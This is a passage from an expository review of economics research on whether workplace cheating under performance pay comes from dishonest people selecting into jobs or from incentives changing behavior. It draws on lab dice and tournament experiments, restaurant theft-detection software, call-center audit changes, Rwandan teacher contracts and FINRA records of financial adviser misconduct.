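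The students also fall into groups like those in the sales office. Thirty-six percent overstated their results under both schemes, as opportunists would, and 28 percent never did. Another 27 percent overstated only in the tournament, like the pressured salespeople. The last 9 percent overstated only on the piece rate, which fits none of the types and suggests that some overstatements were miscounts. A student whose only overstatement was by a single grid may well have made a mistake. Counting these students as honest raises the honest group to 48 percent and reduces the pressured group to 13 percent.

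Given a choice, 41 students entered the tournament. They included about 17 of the 43 students who had lied under both schemes (40 percent) and about 8 of the 33 who had never lied (24 percent). If the two groups had been equally likely to enter, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in six.

Faravelli and colleagues found stronger evidence after adjusting for characteristics such as gender and willingness to take risks. Having lied earlier raised the probability of entering by a statistically significant 9 to 16 percentage points, depending on how they defined a liar. But their calculation treats each session as a unit, and with only about four sessions, this method tends to make results look more certain than they are.

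The students' own explanations support the idea that liars sought out the tournament. About one in ten said they planned to cheat, and 80 percent of these students entered. A similar number said they expected others to cheat, and none of them entered. Confidence also mattered, since 92 percent of those who said they were good at the task entered.

Faravelli and colleagues also suggest that people who lie only under competitive pressure avoid competition when they can. If so, letting people choose their scheme would protect a firm from some of the behavioral change that a steep scheme would otherwise cause. The evidence is thin. The percentages above imply that about 16 of the 43 students who had lied under just one scheme entered the tournament, nearly the same rate as among those who always lied. The suggestion depends on treating the small overstatements as mistakes.

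Liars may also differ from honest students in other ways that affect how they choose to be paid. In *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, Dohmen and Falk (2006) let people choose between fixed pay and several kinds of variable pay. Productive people and those willing to take risks were more likely to choose variable pay, while those who cared more about what others received were less likely to enter tournaments. In Queensland, a successful lie in the tournament took money from another student. Some honest students may therefore have stayed out because they did not want to compete at someone else's expense, rather than because they disliked lying.

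The tournament did not end up with many more lies than the piece rate, although it seemed to attract more liars. After the students had chosen, 66 percent in the tournament overstated their results, compared with 59 percent on the piece rate. The average overstatement was 5.6 grids in the tournament and 4.2 on the piece rate. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the difference in size became significant after adjustments. The 66 percent is also barely higher than the 63 percent who lied when everyone had to compete. That comparison is rough, because lying on the piece rate had also become more common by the time students chose, but imposing the tournament apparently created more liars than letting people choose it did.

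A few honest entrants partly explain this. Students who had never lied solved an average of 2.4 grids when they had to compete and 5.0 when they chose to. There were only about eight of them, so this doubling is uncertain. But together with other relatively honest entrants, they raised output in the tournament to the same level as on the piece rate. They resemble the very good salesperson who prefers the bonus job because he or she expects to meet the target honestly.

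The order of the schemes also mattered. Among students who started with the piece rate, 36 percent lied on it. Among those who had already been through the tournament, 55 percent did, and their average overstatement was 5.1 grids, compared with 1.4. This looks like a habit, though not one reinforced by reward, because the students had not yet learned whether lying in the tournament had earned them any money. Perhaps having lied once made it easier to lie again. The difference could also be partly chance, since there were only about two sessions for each order, and students in the tournament-first sessions also lied more in the tournament than students in the other sessions did.

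### Charging for the chance to cheat

Tournaments attract confident people as well as liars, so they are not ideal for isolating a preference for cheating. Houdek and colleagues used a guessing game that required no skill and had no opponents. In three experiments, 2,124 people could choose between two versions of the game that differed only in whether cheating was possible.

In the first experiment, 622 Czech and Chinese participants predicted whether each of ten dice rolls would be odd or even, and earned about $1.50 for each correct prediction. In the honest version, they entered their prediction before the roll. In the cheating version, they made it in their heads, saw the result and then reported whether they had been right. Everyone tried both versions. For the last round, the experimenters assigned half of the participants to a version at random and let the others choose a version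 or ask for a random one. About 30 percent of those with a choice picked the cheating version, 25 percent picked the honest one and the rest left it to chance.

Those who chose the cheating version reported 7.3 correct predictions out of ten, while those assigned to it reported 6.1. An honest person would average 5. Those who chose it had already reported more in the trial round, 6.6 against 5.9, so about half of the gap existed before anyone chose. The rest appeared because their reports rose while those of the assigned group hardly changed. This suggests that selection and behavioral change contributed about equally, but the estimate is tentative because there was no such rise in the second experiment.

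Luck could explain part of the early gap. Someone who happened to guess well in the cheating version might want to play it again even if they had never cheated. But luck cannot explain the gap in the last round, because both groups were predicting new rolls by then.

The second experiment tested whether a fee would keep cheats out. Its 501 Czech participants predicted twelve rolls in each round, and each additional correct prediction paid more than the one before, from 5 crowns for the first to 60 for the twelfth. Everyone chose a version twice, once with no fee and once with a 25-crown fee (a little over a dollar) for the cheating version. The fee reduced the share choosing that version from about 58 percent to 38 percent.

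The people who stayed out were mostly those with little to gain from entering. An honest player can expect six correct predictions in either version and has no reason to pay for one of them. Someone who would add one false success to six real ones gains 35 crowns in a round that counts, but only 10 after the fee, which may not make up for the discomfort of lying. Someone who intends to report twelve successes gains 285 crowns, so the fee is small by comparison.

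The reports fit this explanation. People who chose the cheating version only when it was free reported about seven or eight correct predictions, while the 144 who chose it both when it was free and when it carried a fee reported about ten. The fee therefore selected a more dishonest group by screening out lighter cheaters. But these 144 people also cheated slightly more when they had paid, reporting 10.5 correct predictions instead of 10.05. This raised their average earnings by 22 crowns, nearly the full fee. They may have wanted their money back, or felt that paying entitled them to cheat.

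The fee may still have reduced total cheating, since it kept out many people who would have cheated a little. But Houdek and colleagues warn that license fees and low salaries could similarly leave real occupations mainly with people who expect to make up the money dishonestly. That is plausible, but how people respond to a fee of about a dollar is weak evidence of how they choose a career.

Telling people that cheating was unpopular also failed to discourage them. Houdek and colleagues told some participants that only 30 percent of people in an earlier study had wanted the cheating version, and told others that only 25 percent had wanted the honest one. In the first group, 67 percent then chose the cheating version, compared with 57 percent in the second. Perhaps people felt that cheating did less harm if few others did it, but the experiment did not test this.

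In the third experiment, 1,001 people online could win £1 by predicting two coin tosses correctly. An honest player succeeds a quarter of the time. If a proportion *d* of players would report success whatever happened, the share reporting success should be 0.25 + 0.75*d*. In the trial round of the cheating version, 44.5 percent reported success, which makes *d* about 26 percent. The estimate was 34 percent for people who later chose the cheating version and 17 percent for those who chose the honest one.

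That difference may again be partly due to luck, since honest winners may also have wanted to repeat the version in which they had won. The comparison in the final round avoids this problem, but its result was less clear. An estimated 43 percent of those who chose the cheating version cheated, against 32 percent of those assigned to it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). One report per round measures cheating imprecisely, so a real effect may have been too small for the experiment to detect.

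These experiments also give some idea of how well an employer could screen for honesty. Houdek and colleagues gave participants a personality questionnaire that measures honesty-humility. People with low scores were more likely to choose the cheating version in both laboratory experiments, but the correlations were modest (0.13 and 0.30). The score did not predict choices in the online experiment.

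### Changing the job after people have chosen it

When people choose a pay scheme because it rewards cheating, their conduct under it reflects both their own character and the scheme's incentives. Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Selection into Corruption*, separated these influences by changing a job after some participants had chosen it.

They first asked 398 students at a private university in Bogotá to roll a die 40 times in private and paid them for every point they reported. An honest student would average 140 points. The students reported an average of 158, and 30 percent of them claimed totals that an honest person would reach only about one time in a hundred.

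The students then chose between two jobs. One paid for solving sums. The other paid a fixed amount of a little under $4 for dividing a fund worth about $4.50 among five charities by putting banknotes into envelopes. The fund consisted of real banknotes in some sessions and toy notes in others. The toy notes represented the same donations but were worthless to anyone who kept them. The instructions never suggested stealing, but they made clear that nobody in the room could see how each student divided the fund.

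When the fund was in toy notes, 31.5 percent of students chose the charity job. Real money reduced that share by about 10 percentage points, because it put off honest students more than it attracted dishonest ones. Students with plausible dice totals became 17 percentage points less likely to choose the job, while those with suspiciously high totals became about 6 points more likely.

Brassiolo and colleagues suggest that honest students did not want to belong to a corrupt environment. Some may also have wanted to avoid temptation. Houdek describes an experiment by Dana, Cain and Dawes in which people could divide $10 with a stranger, or take $9 without the stranger ever knowing there had been money to share. A third of the participants took the $9, although they could have kept the full $10 by giving the stranger nothing.

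In one group of sessions, students chose between the jobs when the fund was in toy notes, and the experimenter then announced that it would be real money. These students now had a chance to steal, though they had not chosen a job that offered one. The table compares them with the students whose job did not change.

| Notes when students chose the job | Notes they handled | Students who kept some | Share of fund kept |
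|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Toy | 5% | 3% |
| Toy | Real | 10% | 5% |
| Real | Real | 70% | 45% |

The change to real money raised the share of students who kept something by only 5 points, which could easily be chance. Students who had chosen the job for real money and those who had chosen it for toy money differed by about 60 points. Brassiolo and colleagues conclude that selection was the main cause of the theft. However, the groups were small, and the percentages correspond to 2 of 42 students, 4 of 42, and 19 of 27.

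As in the sales office, the conclusion also depends on how one counts an interaction. The experiment has no group that chose the job for real money and then received toy notes. Such students would presumably have kept few of the worthless notes. If so, the change in who took the job would have made almost no difference on its own, and nearly all of the theft required both dishonest students and real money. An analyst who counted the change in people first would then attribute almost the whole rise in theft to behavioral change. Either replacing the cash or keeping the students who had chosen the job without it would have prevented most of the theft, however one counts the interaction.

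Timing may also have made the response to real money look smaller than it was. Students who learned of the cash after choosing the job had less time to realize that they could take some than those who knew about it when they chose. They had also just agreed to do a charitable job for a fixed wage, and may have felt more committed to doing it properly. The result shows that people who chose the job without expecting to steal rarely began to do so when the chance arose. It does not show how a random group of students would have behaved. The abstract of the published version, *Self-Selection into corruption* (2021), still reports that the job attracted the most dishonest students and repelled the most honest, but no longer describes selection as the main driver.

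### Leaving a group and getting hired

Selection can work through departures as well as entry. Cialdini, Li and colleagues (2019), in *How Bad Apples Promote Bad Barrels*, ran two experiments in which participants belonged to groups with either an ethical or an unethical leader and could choose to leave. Participants were more likely to leave an unethical leader, and those who stayed with one were more likely than those who left to cheat their own group in a later task. The departures therefore left the unethical leader with a less honest group, even if no individual became less honest.

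Cialdini and colleagues also surveyed people at two points in time and found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Psychological distress seemed to explain why people with unethical leaders wanted to leave. But the survey measured intentions, and people who want to leave often stay because they need the salary. The experiments varied the leader's conduct, not the pay. A steep bonus could start the same process if it led a firm to promote managers who cheat, but the experiments did not test whether bonuses have that effect.

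Employers can add to the selection by rewarding people who cheat. In *Cheating in Labour Markets* (Drouvelis and Kocher, 2021), some participants acted as managers and offered others wages after seeing their scores on number puzzles. When workers could report their own scores unchecked, they inflated them, and managers offered higher wages to those who cheated. The managers apparently did not allow enough for the possibility of lying. The workers then solved puzzles for the managers under supervision, and those with higher wages did not perform better. Neither side could choose a pay scheme, but the result suggests that a firm hiring on claimed results could favor liars even if they are no more likely than others to apply.

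### Small stakes and no consequences

The sums in these experiments were small. The online participants could win only £1, and even a Queensland student who won the tournament with a report of 20 grids earned 40 Australian dollars. Selection and behavioral change could both be stronger with the larger rewards in a real sales office, but the experiments provide little evidence about which would grow more.

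Liars in these experiments also faced no punishment and had almost no reason to fear being caught, so sorting by honesty may have been stronger than it would be in a firm with regular audits. Some people may be honest at work only because they fear dismissal, and an experiment without penalties would count them as liars.

Concern for reputation can deter dishonest people from a job or attract them to it. Houdek points out that other people can often see where someone works, so choosing an employer known for dishonesty may harm a career, which could keep even dishonest people away. In some occupations, though, colleagues may regard a talent for deception as a sign of competence. Laboratory participants choose in private and leave after an hour or two, so neither effect has time to develop.

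Most of the participants were also students, who had little experience of working under such incentive schemes. The online experiment reached a wider range of people and found weaker evidence of selection, but it also offered less money and measured cheating less precisely, so it is hard to tell which of these differences explains the weaker evidence.

Participants may also behave as they think the experimenter wants. Houdek raises this concern about experiments that offer a version that allows cheating and one that doesn't, since they can easily guess what the researcher is studying. Brassiolo and colleagues reduced this risk by never mentioning theft, and still found strong sorting.

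These experiments are better suited to studying how people respond to incentives than how rewards build habits. In Queensland, students did not find out whether a lie had earned them anything until they had finished all the tasks. The dice players knew what their reports were worth, but they played only a few rounds, and only one counted for pay, so they had little time to form a habit.

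## Field experiments and staged rollouts inside firms and schools

Unlike a laboratory participant, an employee who steals can do it every shift for years, learn tricks from colleagues and be fired for it. Researchers who want to observe this conduct have to work inside real organizations, where they have less control because employers rarely let outsiders decide who joins, who leaves and how much each person earns. But many employers keep records of what the same people did before and after a change, and a few have agreed to assign the change at random.

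### Theft at 392 restaurants

Waiters in American chain restaurants work under a form of performance pay. Their fixed wage is usually at or below the legal minimum, and they add to it with tips of around 15 percent of each bill. They can earn more by selling more drinks, giving better service, or stealing. In a common scam, a customer pays for a drink and leaves, and the waiter then uses the restaurant's computer to move that drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. Both customers pay, but the restaurant has a record of only one drink, so the waiter keeps the other payment.

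Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied five restaurant chains that installed software to catch this and similar scams. The software searched the sales records and sent managers a weekly report on each waiter it flagged. The data cover 392 restaurants in 38 states between March 2010 and February 2012. The vendor also ran the software on records from before the installation, which revealed thefts that managers had never known about and let the researchers compare theft before and after the software arrived.

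As at Safelite, some locations changed before others. The vendor's technicians installed the software according to their own schedule, not according to how much theft each restaurant had. Pierce and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison, which compared the change in theft at restaurants that had just received the software with the change over the same weeks at the others. To check that the method did not find effects where none existed, they shuffled the installation dates among the restaurants 60 times and repeated the analysis. The false dates almost never produced a significant effect.

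Recorded theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant, or 22 percent. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7 percent, which is more than 100 times the fall in recorded theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that waiters who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, and tips did rise slightly as a share of the bill. But the software may also have stopped much theft that it could not detect. That would raise recorded revenue too, because drink sales that waiters had been hiding would now appear in the accounts.

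### Comparing people with themselves

Managers could have used the reports to replace thieves with honest staff, or the same waiters could have stopped stealing. To find out which had happened, Pierce and colleagues estimated the effect on each waiter's hourly theft in two ways. Leaving out some adjustments for which shifts people worked, both use the same equation:

theft per hour = baseline + β × (1 if the software is installed, 0 if not) + week effect + error

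In one version, each restaurant has its own baseline, and β is the average change at a restaurant, regardless of who is working there. In the other, each worker has a baseline, which economists call a worker fixed effect. β then measures how much workers' theft changed from their own earlier levels, so the estimate depends on people who worked at the restaurant both before and after the installation. As in Lazear's study, the difference between the two estimates is the part due to selection.

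Suppose two of a restaurant's ten waiters steal $10 an hour each, so theft averages $2 an hour per waiter. If both thieves leave when the software arrives and two honest people replace them, the average falls to zero. β is then −$2 with a restaurant baseline but zero with worker baselines, because the eight waiters who stayed behave as before. If the two thieves instead stay and stop stealing, β is −$2 with either baseline, and none of the drop comes from selection.

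The actual results resembled the pattern expected if the thieves had stayed and stolen less. Theft averaged about 15 cents an hour over the whole period. It fell by 5.3 cents an hour with restaurant baselines and by 5.6 cents with worker baselines, so changes in the same workers' behavior could account for the entire fall. However, each estimate has a margin of error of nearly 2 cents, so the analysis could have missed a small contribution from selection.

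Selection may matter more on a cruder measure, the chance that a waiter had any recorded theft in a given week. That chance fell by 1.7 percentage points with restaurant baselines and 1.2 with worker baselines. Taken literally, the difference means that changes in staff account for about 30 percent of the fall. This is weak evidence, because the difference is no larger than the uncertainty in either number and the two calculations did not adjust for shifts in the same way. Still, it suggests that it is safer to credit behavioral change with "almost all" of the fall in theft than with "all" of it.

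### Thieves who left

Some selection did take place. Pierce and colleagues used "known thieves" to mean waiters with thefts recorded before the installation, although only the researchers knew about those thefts. After the software arrived, known thieves became 14 percent more likely to leave in any given week, while other staff became about 17 percent less likely to. The gap between the groups is more reliable than the rise among known thieves, because when the researchers changed one technical assumption, the gap stayed about the same size but known thieves no longer left more often than before.

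Managers do not seem to have fired many of the thieves. Thieves were not especially likely to leave in the two weeks after a theft appeared in a report, as they should have been if managers were firing them. In interviews, most managers said they were reluctant to dismiss anyone, because training is expensive and they would have had to replace a large part of their staff. Many had worked as waiters and already knew the scams. They tended to tell staff about the new system and do nothing more. The thieves who left were probably looking for a restaurant where they could still steal, as Pierce and colleagues suggest, though nobody tracked them to their next job.

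Faster departures can have a negligible selection effect because turnover takes time to change a workforce. The study's counts imply that fewer than one in 50 known thieves left in a typical week before the installation. A 14 percent increase in that rate means only about three extra departures per hundred known thieves over three months. If the gap lasted for several years, selection could matter much more.

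Managers may also have reduced the thieves' influence without dismissing them. Known thieves' weekly hours stayed the same, while other waiters worked 2.2 hours more. Honest staff thus did a larger share of the work, which is a kind of selection even if nobody leaves. The comparison of hourly theft would not capture this shift, because it weights each waiter's week equally regardless of hours worked.

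### What monitoring can reveal about the origin of theft

The restaurants began watching their staff more closely but did not change how they paid them. Suppose every thief had taken the job because it offered chances to steal. Sorting would then explain why the restaurants had thieves, but those workers would still have had good reason to stop when the software arrived, and the whole fall in theft would count as behavioral change in the estimate with worker baselines. The study therefore shows that an employer can reduce theft without replacing the thieves, but not whether the job made them steal or attracted people who already did.

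The working paper version of *Cleaning House* concluded that misconduct results primarily from managers' policies, not from differences in people's ethics. The published abstract says only that individual differences do not fully explain misconduct. This weaker claim fits the data better, because most waiters had no recorded theft before the installation, although they had similar pay and opportunities.

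The software also recorded only flagrant theft. Its designers wanted to avoid accusing honest people, so it ignored anything a waiter could plausibly explain. The theft it reported averaged $108 a week per restaurant, and managers believed the true losses were much larger. A waiter who switched to a subtler scam, or began taking food from the kitchen, would appear to have become honest.

Monitoring people for one kind of misconduct apparently does little to discourage other kinds. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment, Belot and Schröder hired students to identify euro coins and checked some students' work for mistakes. Checking improved the work only when the penalties were harsh, and it made the students less punctual. It had no effect on theft of the coins, and about 10 percent of the students stole overall.

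The restaurants installed a second product at the same time, a weekly ranking of waiters by productivity, which might have caused some of the gains in revenue. Pierce and colleagues therefore looked separately at bartenders, who were not in the rankings. Bartenders' revenue rose by a similar amount. Their recorded theft also fell by nearly as much as other workers', but there were too few bartenders to rule out chance.

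The follow-up was short, and some restaurants had the software for less than three months before the data ended. The weekly reduction in theft grew from $7 in the first month to $29 in the second and $48 in the third. Waiters may have had a reinforced habit of stealing that weakened as it stopped paying. The same pattern would appear if they were responding to incentives but needed some weeks to learn that managers were reading the reports. Part of the growth may also reflect which restaurants still had data in the third month.

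### Workers who noticed that nobody was checking

The fundraising company mentioned earlier ran the opposite kind of experiment, making its checks seem rarer. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) analyzed the results in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*. Callers earned a salary plus a bonus based on how many people promised to donate. Because donations took weeks to arrive, the company paid the bonus on the promises callers reported and telephoned a sample of donors to check. If a donor denied making a promise, the company deducted the bonus for it from the caller's pay.

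In June 1994 the company began checking 25 percent of promises at four of its 16 call centers, but told callers and their supervisors about only some of the results. The audit rate had been 10 percent at all four centers, and now appeared to staff to be 0, 2, 5 or 10 percent, depending on the center. Nobody at the centers knew about the experiment, so they could detect the change only from their weekly deductions. Nagin and colleagues counted a promise as suspicious if the telephone number was disconnected or the person said they had never agreed to give. The table covers employees who had answered a survey just before the change. They saw their first altered report at the end of the first week, so any response should appear in the second.

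| Audit rate visible to staff | Employees surveyed | Suspicious promises, first week | Suspicious promises, second week | Employees whose number rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 |
| 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 |
| 10% | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 |

Suspicious promises rose by about half at the center where audits seemed to have stopped. Results elsewhere were mixed, with suspicious promises falling at the center with a visible audit rate of 2 percent and rising at the one where the rate had not changed. But at the center with no visible audits, the number of donors who had really promised and then changed their minds fell from 40 to 27, so the rise there was probably not just due to a run of unreliable donors.

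Later in the experiment the company changed some of the visible rates, which provided a better test. Nagin and colleagues compared each employee with their own baseline, as in the restaurant study, and used only the differences in undetected false promises that the company's audit settings had created. Each suspicious promise that an employee got away with led to about 0.7 more the following week, which is behavioral change because the comparison is within the same employee.

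But many employees did not respond. Even at the center with no visible audits, 23 of the 39 reported no more suspicious promises than before. In a typical week of the experiment, the median employee had almost no suspicious promises, while those near the top had three to ten. Employees who thought the company treated them well reacted less. Among them, an undetected false promise was followed by 0.9 more the next week, compared with 1.6 among the rest.

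Because of these differences, the size of a behavioral change depends on who the workers are. The same cut in audits would have done less damage at a center staffed by people like the 23. This interaction made it impossible to divide the sales office's problem neatly between the two routes.

Nagin and colleagues call an employee who weighs the gains from cheating against the risks a rational cheater. Such an employee should be more careful when they have more to lose from being fired. Yet employees who expected to have trouble finding similar work reacted more strongly when cheating went undetected. Nagin and colleagues speculate that some of these employees had poor impulse control and knew it was likely to get them into trouble with employers.

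A reinforced habit could also explain much of the behavior. After the first week, each undetected false promise was followed by about 1.3 more the next week, while a detected one had no measurable effect on the next week's total. But employees could also have worked out that the checks had stopped. Nagin and colleagues calculate that someone who invented four promises a week under a 10 percent audit rate would have a one in four chance of seeing no deductions. The chance that three such employees would all see none is less than 2 percent, so if they compared notes, they would have good reason to suspect that the checks had stopped. The experiment did not record what employees said to each other or believed, so it cannot distinguish habit from foresight.

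Pay stayed the same in that experiment, as in the restaurants. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, by Flory, Leibbrandt and List, reports an experiment that varied pay at another call center, with more than 80 workers and 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers based on their performance relative to one another raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but it also caused considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues. This experiment is closer to the sales office, but it concerns how people act under a contract, not which contract they would seek.

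### Workers who could choose to report their own hours

*Self-Selection and Dishonest Behavior* (Vranka, Hudík and colleagues, 2020) tested sorting in a real job. Several of the researchers also worked on the dice experiments, in which people could choose a version that allowed cheating. The participants were 284 people whom an IT firm had hired for an online task. About two-thirds could choose either to let the firm's software time them or to write down their own hours and send them to a manager. The rest had to report their own hours. The software secretly timed everyone, so the researchers could compare reported hours with measured hours.

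Of the 186 people with a choice, 131 chose automatic timing. The 55 who preferred to report their own hours did not overstate them more than people who had no choice; the best estimate is about 4 minutes less. People with low scores for honesty-humility, the trait that had predicted choices in the dice games, were no more likely to want to report their own hours.

The results may differ from the laboratory's partly because workers cheated too little for sorting to have much effect. The median worker who reported their own hours claimed only 5 minutes too many. Thirty-eight percent claimed less time than the software recorded, which suggests many people were guessing. Only seven of the 153 overstated their time by more than two hours. The dice players could earn more with every false report and had no continuing relationship with the experimenter, whereas an online worker who adds 5 minutes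 gains very little and may hope for more work from the same firm.

The options also differed in ways unrelated to cheating. Keeping a record of one's hours takes effort, while some honest people may dislike having software track their mouse. These reasons could easily outweigh a weak preference for cheating. The workers also knew that the firm could time them automatically, so those inclined to cheat might have suspected that it would check their records.

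The measurement was also imprecise. The software treated 10 seconds without mouse movement as inactivity, so someone who stopped to read or think could honestly report more work time than it recorded. With only 55 people in the group that chose to report their own hours, the results are compatible with that group overstating its time by anywhere from 30 minutes less to 21 minutes more than the others. The experiment therefore makes strong sorting in this job unlikely, but it does not contradict the laboratory findings. It also shows how choice can reduce cheating even without sorting by honesty, since 70 percent of those given a choice gave up the opportunity to misreport.

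### Advertising one contract and paying another

None of these workplaces had everything needed to measure both routes. The restaurants and call centers had little or no sorting into a new scheme, and the IT firm had no measure of how its workers behaved before they chose. A real sales office would have data for only two of the four cells in the earlier table. An employer can fill in the other two by advertising a job with one contract and then, after people accept, randomly assigning the contract they will actually work under.

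In *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) tested performance pay among primary school teachers in Rwanda. They divided six districts into 18 job markets by location and subject. They advertised performance pay in seven markets, a fixed payment in seven, and a mixture in four. The performance contract paid a yearly bonus of 100,000 francs (about $136, or 15 percent of a salary) to the best fifth of teachers in a district. Half of a teacher's score came from pupils' test results and half from the teacher's own attendance, lesson plans and observed teaching. The fixed contract paid everyone 20,000 francs, so the two cost the same on average.

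After the new teachers had taken up their posts, Leaver and colleagues randomly assigned the 164 schools to either performance pay or a fixed payment, so some teachers received a different contract from the one they had applied for. Disappointment could have affected how they worked, so every recruit also received 80,000 francs for staying through the year. A teacher who had hoped to win 100,000 francs in performance pay but ended up on the fixed contract still received 100,000 in total. Nobody refused the new terms.

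The table shows the effect on pupils' learning in the second year, in standard deviations of their scores, compared with pupils whose teachers both applied for and received the fixed payment. A gain of 0.16 would move a middle-ranked pupil past about 6 percent of the others.

| | Applied for fixed pay | Applied for performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Received fixed pay** | 0 | 0.03 |
| **Received performance pay** | 0.18 | 0.17 |

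Differences across a row measure sorting, because the kind of person changes while pay stays constant, and differences down a column measure behavioral change, because similar people are paid differently. The effect of behavioral change was clearly larger than that of sorting. The estimated interaction between the two was slightly negative, at −0.04, with a plausible range of −0.22 to 0.13.

Leaver and colleagues' main estimates, which leave out the interaction, are 0.16 for behavioral change and 0.04 for sorting, for a total of 0.20. The 0.04 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With only 18 job markets, the experiment could measure the effect of a school's contract much more precisely than the effect of an advertisement. Sorting also had little time to occur, because the advertisements appeared in November, applications were due in December, and the applicants had all trained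 as teachers before they heard of the bonus.

Performance pay did attract different people in one respect, their generosity to pupils. When the recruits arrived, each received 2,000 francs to keep or to spend on notebooks and pens for pupils. On average they gave away a little over a quarter, but those who had applied for performance pay gave about 10 percentage points less than the others. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts this kind of sorting. Yet the less generous recruits taught at least as well as the others, attended as often and prepared as many lessons.

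The contract may also have made people less generous. Among recruits who stayed until the end, those on performance pay gave about 4 percentage points less than those on fixed pay, adjusting for what each gave at the start. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, the difference in generosity came more from sorting than from behavioral change, while the gain in learning came more from behavioral change. Safelite had a similar contrast between sick leave and output.

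Brown and Andrabi ran a similar experiment in 243 schools in Pakistan and found that sorting mattered more than it had in Rwanda. Performance pay's total effect on test scores was about twice as large when they counted the teachers it attracted as when they counted only existing staff. Nobody knows how far the difference between the two countries reflects the schools, the contracts or the time teachers had to move, but it is a good reason not to treat the proportions from one workplace as a general rule.

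Neither experiment was designed to measure rule-breaking. Keeping the 2,000 francs was selfish, but it broke no rule, and people who give less to pupils are not necessarily more willing to falsify their results. In Rwanda, the researchers had also made cheating difficult. Outside staff read the tests aloud and timed them. They chose pupils at random, and in the first year drew them from a register compiled before teachers could benefit from leaving weak pupils off it. Half of the pupils tested at the end of that year had not taken the first test, so teachers gained little by coaching only the pupils who had. Inspectors arrived unannounced, and a head teacher who said a colleague was present had to produce that colleague.

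Some gaming within the rules was still possible. Teachers on performance pay scored better in observed lessons, but Leaver and colleagues acknowledge that these teachers may have taught better only while being observed. *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022), a companion study of 230 Pakistani schools, compared bonuses based on test scores with bonuses based on a manager's judgment. Both raised test scores by similar amounts, but pupils whose teachers earned bonuses for test scores did comparatively badly on other outcomes, which teachers can neglect without lying.

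The two-stage design could measure lying if the researchers gave teachers a chance to lie. For example, they might let teachers mark some of the tests that determine their bonus and have outsiders mark copies of the same papers. Comparing false marks across the four groups would show how much cheating came from the people the bonus attracted, how much from working under it, and how much occurred only when the two were combined. The experiment in Bogotá, where students divided a charity fund, had only three of these groups.

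## Employment and disciplinary records in finance

Experiments inside firms usually last a year or two, and researchers lose track of anyone who leaves, as they did with the restaurant thieves. Financial advisers in the United States are easier to follow because their regulator publishes a record of each adviser's jobs and offenses.

### What the licensing records contain

People who sell securities to the American public must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that Congress has authorized to police brokers. FINRA posts their records on a public website, BrokerCheck. Each record lists the exams the person has passed, the firms they have worked for, and disclosures such as customer complaints, regulatory penalties, criminal cases and dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing. A researcher can use these records to see whether someone who broke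 the rules at one firm broke them again at the next, and who their colleagues were at the time.

According to *Misconduct and market implications* (2026), a study of how advisers and firms find each other, the industry's pay structures create incentives for misconduct. But BrokerCheck does not record pay, so researchers cannot use its records alone to compare the same adviser before and after a change of pay, as Lazear did with installers at Safelite. The records are more useful for studying what happens when an adviser changes employers or gets new colleagues.

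Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used the records of about 1.2 million people who were registered at some point between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including regulatory penalties and complaints that ended in a settlement or an award to the customer. They left out personal bankruptcies and complaints that customers withdrew or lost. About 7 percent of advisers had a misconduct record. *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024) puts the share with a history of serious misconduct at about one in 15, rising to one in six in some regions and firms.

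Some of these offenses involve poor judgment more than dishonesty. A quarter of the disputes, for example, concerned investments that did not suit the client. In a more detailed 2016 working paper with the same title as the 2019 article, Egan, Matvos and Seru therefore repeated the main analyses using only clearer cases of dishonesty, such as fraud, forgery and unauthorized trading, and found similar results.

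### Repeat offenders and the firms that hire them

In a typical year, 0.6 percent of advisers committed a new recorded offense. If offenses occurred at random, only about 2 percent of offenders would have committed another before the data ended, but 27 percent of currently registered advisers with a record had at least two offenses. Malpractice claims are spread much more widely among American doctors. About 1 percent of doctors face a claim each year, but more than half face one eventually.

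Egan and colleagues also compared advisers who worked for the same firm in the same county and year. Those with a record were 2.4 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to offend that year, making them about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. Anything that affects a whole office equally, such as a pay plan or a market crash, cannot explain this gap.

Advisers may reoffend because they are dishonest or because earlier offenses were rewarded and became a habit. An adviser who gained more in commissions from one unauthorized trade than they lost in penalties might make another, even if they had no special inclination to cheat at the start. The timing of repeat offenses does not show which explanation is right. After an offense, 11 percent of advisers had another the following year, about 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth. A fixed inclination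 to cheat would keep the rate level if nothing else changed. The decline could mean that habits fade, that offenders learn caution, or that the worst of them leave. Some of the early repeats may also be a single episode that led to complaints in two different years.

The table, which uses Egan and colleagues' figures, shows where advisers were a year later.

| One year later | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
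|---|---|---|
| Same firm | 52% | 81% |
| Another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

Firms punish misconduct fairly often: 48 percent of employees who committed it left their firms, although some of them resigned. But 44 percent of those who left found another job in the industry within the year, not far below the 52 percent among those who left without having committed misconduct.

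Advisers who changed firms after misconduct joined smaller firms than colleagues who had left the same employer at the same time. Their new firms also paid almost $15,000 a year less and employed more people with misconduct records. Firms with unusually high misconduct were more forgiving. An offense raised an adviser's chance of leaving by about 24 percentage points at these firms, compared with about 33 points at an average firm. They also hired more people who had just been in trouble elsewhere.

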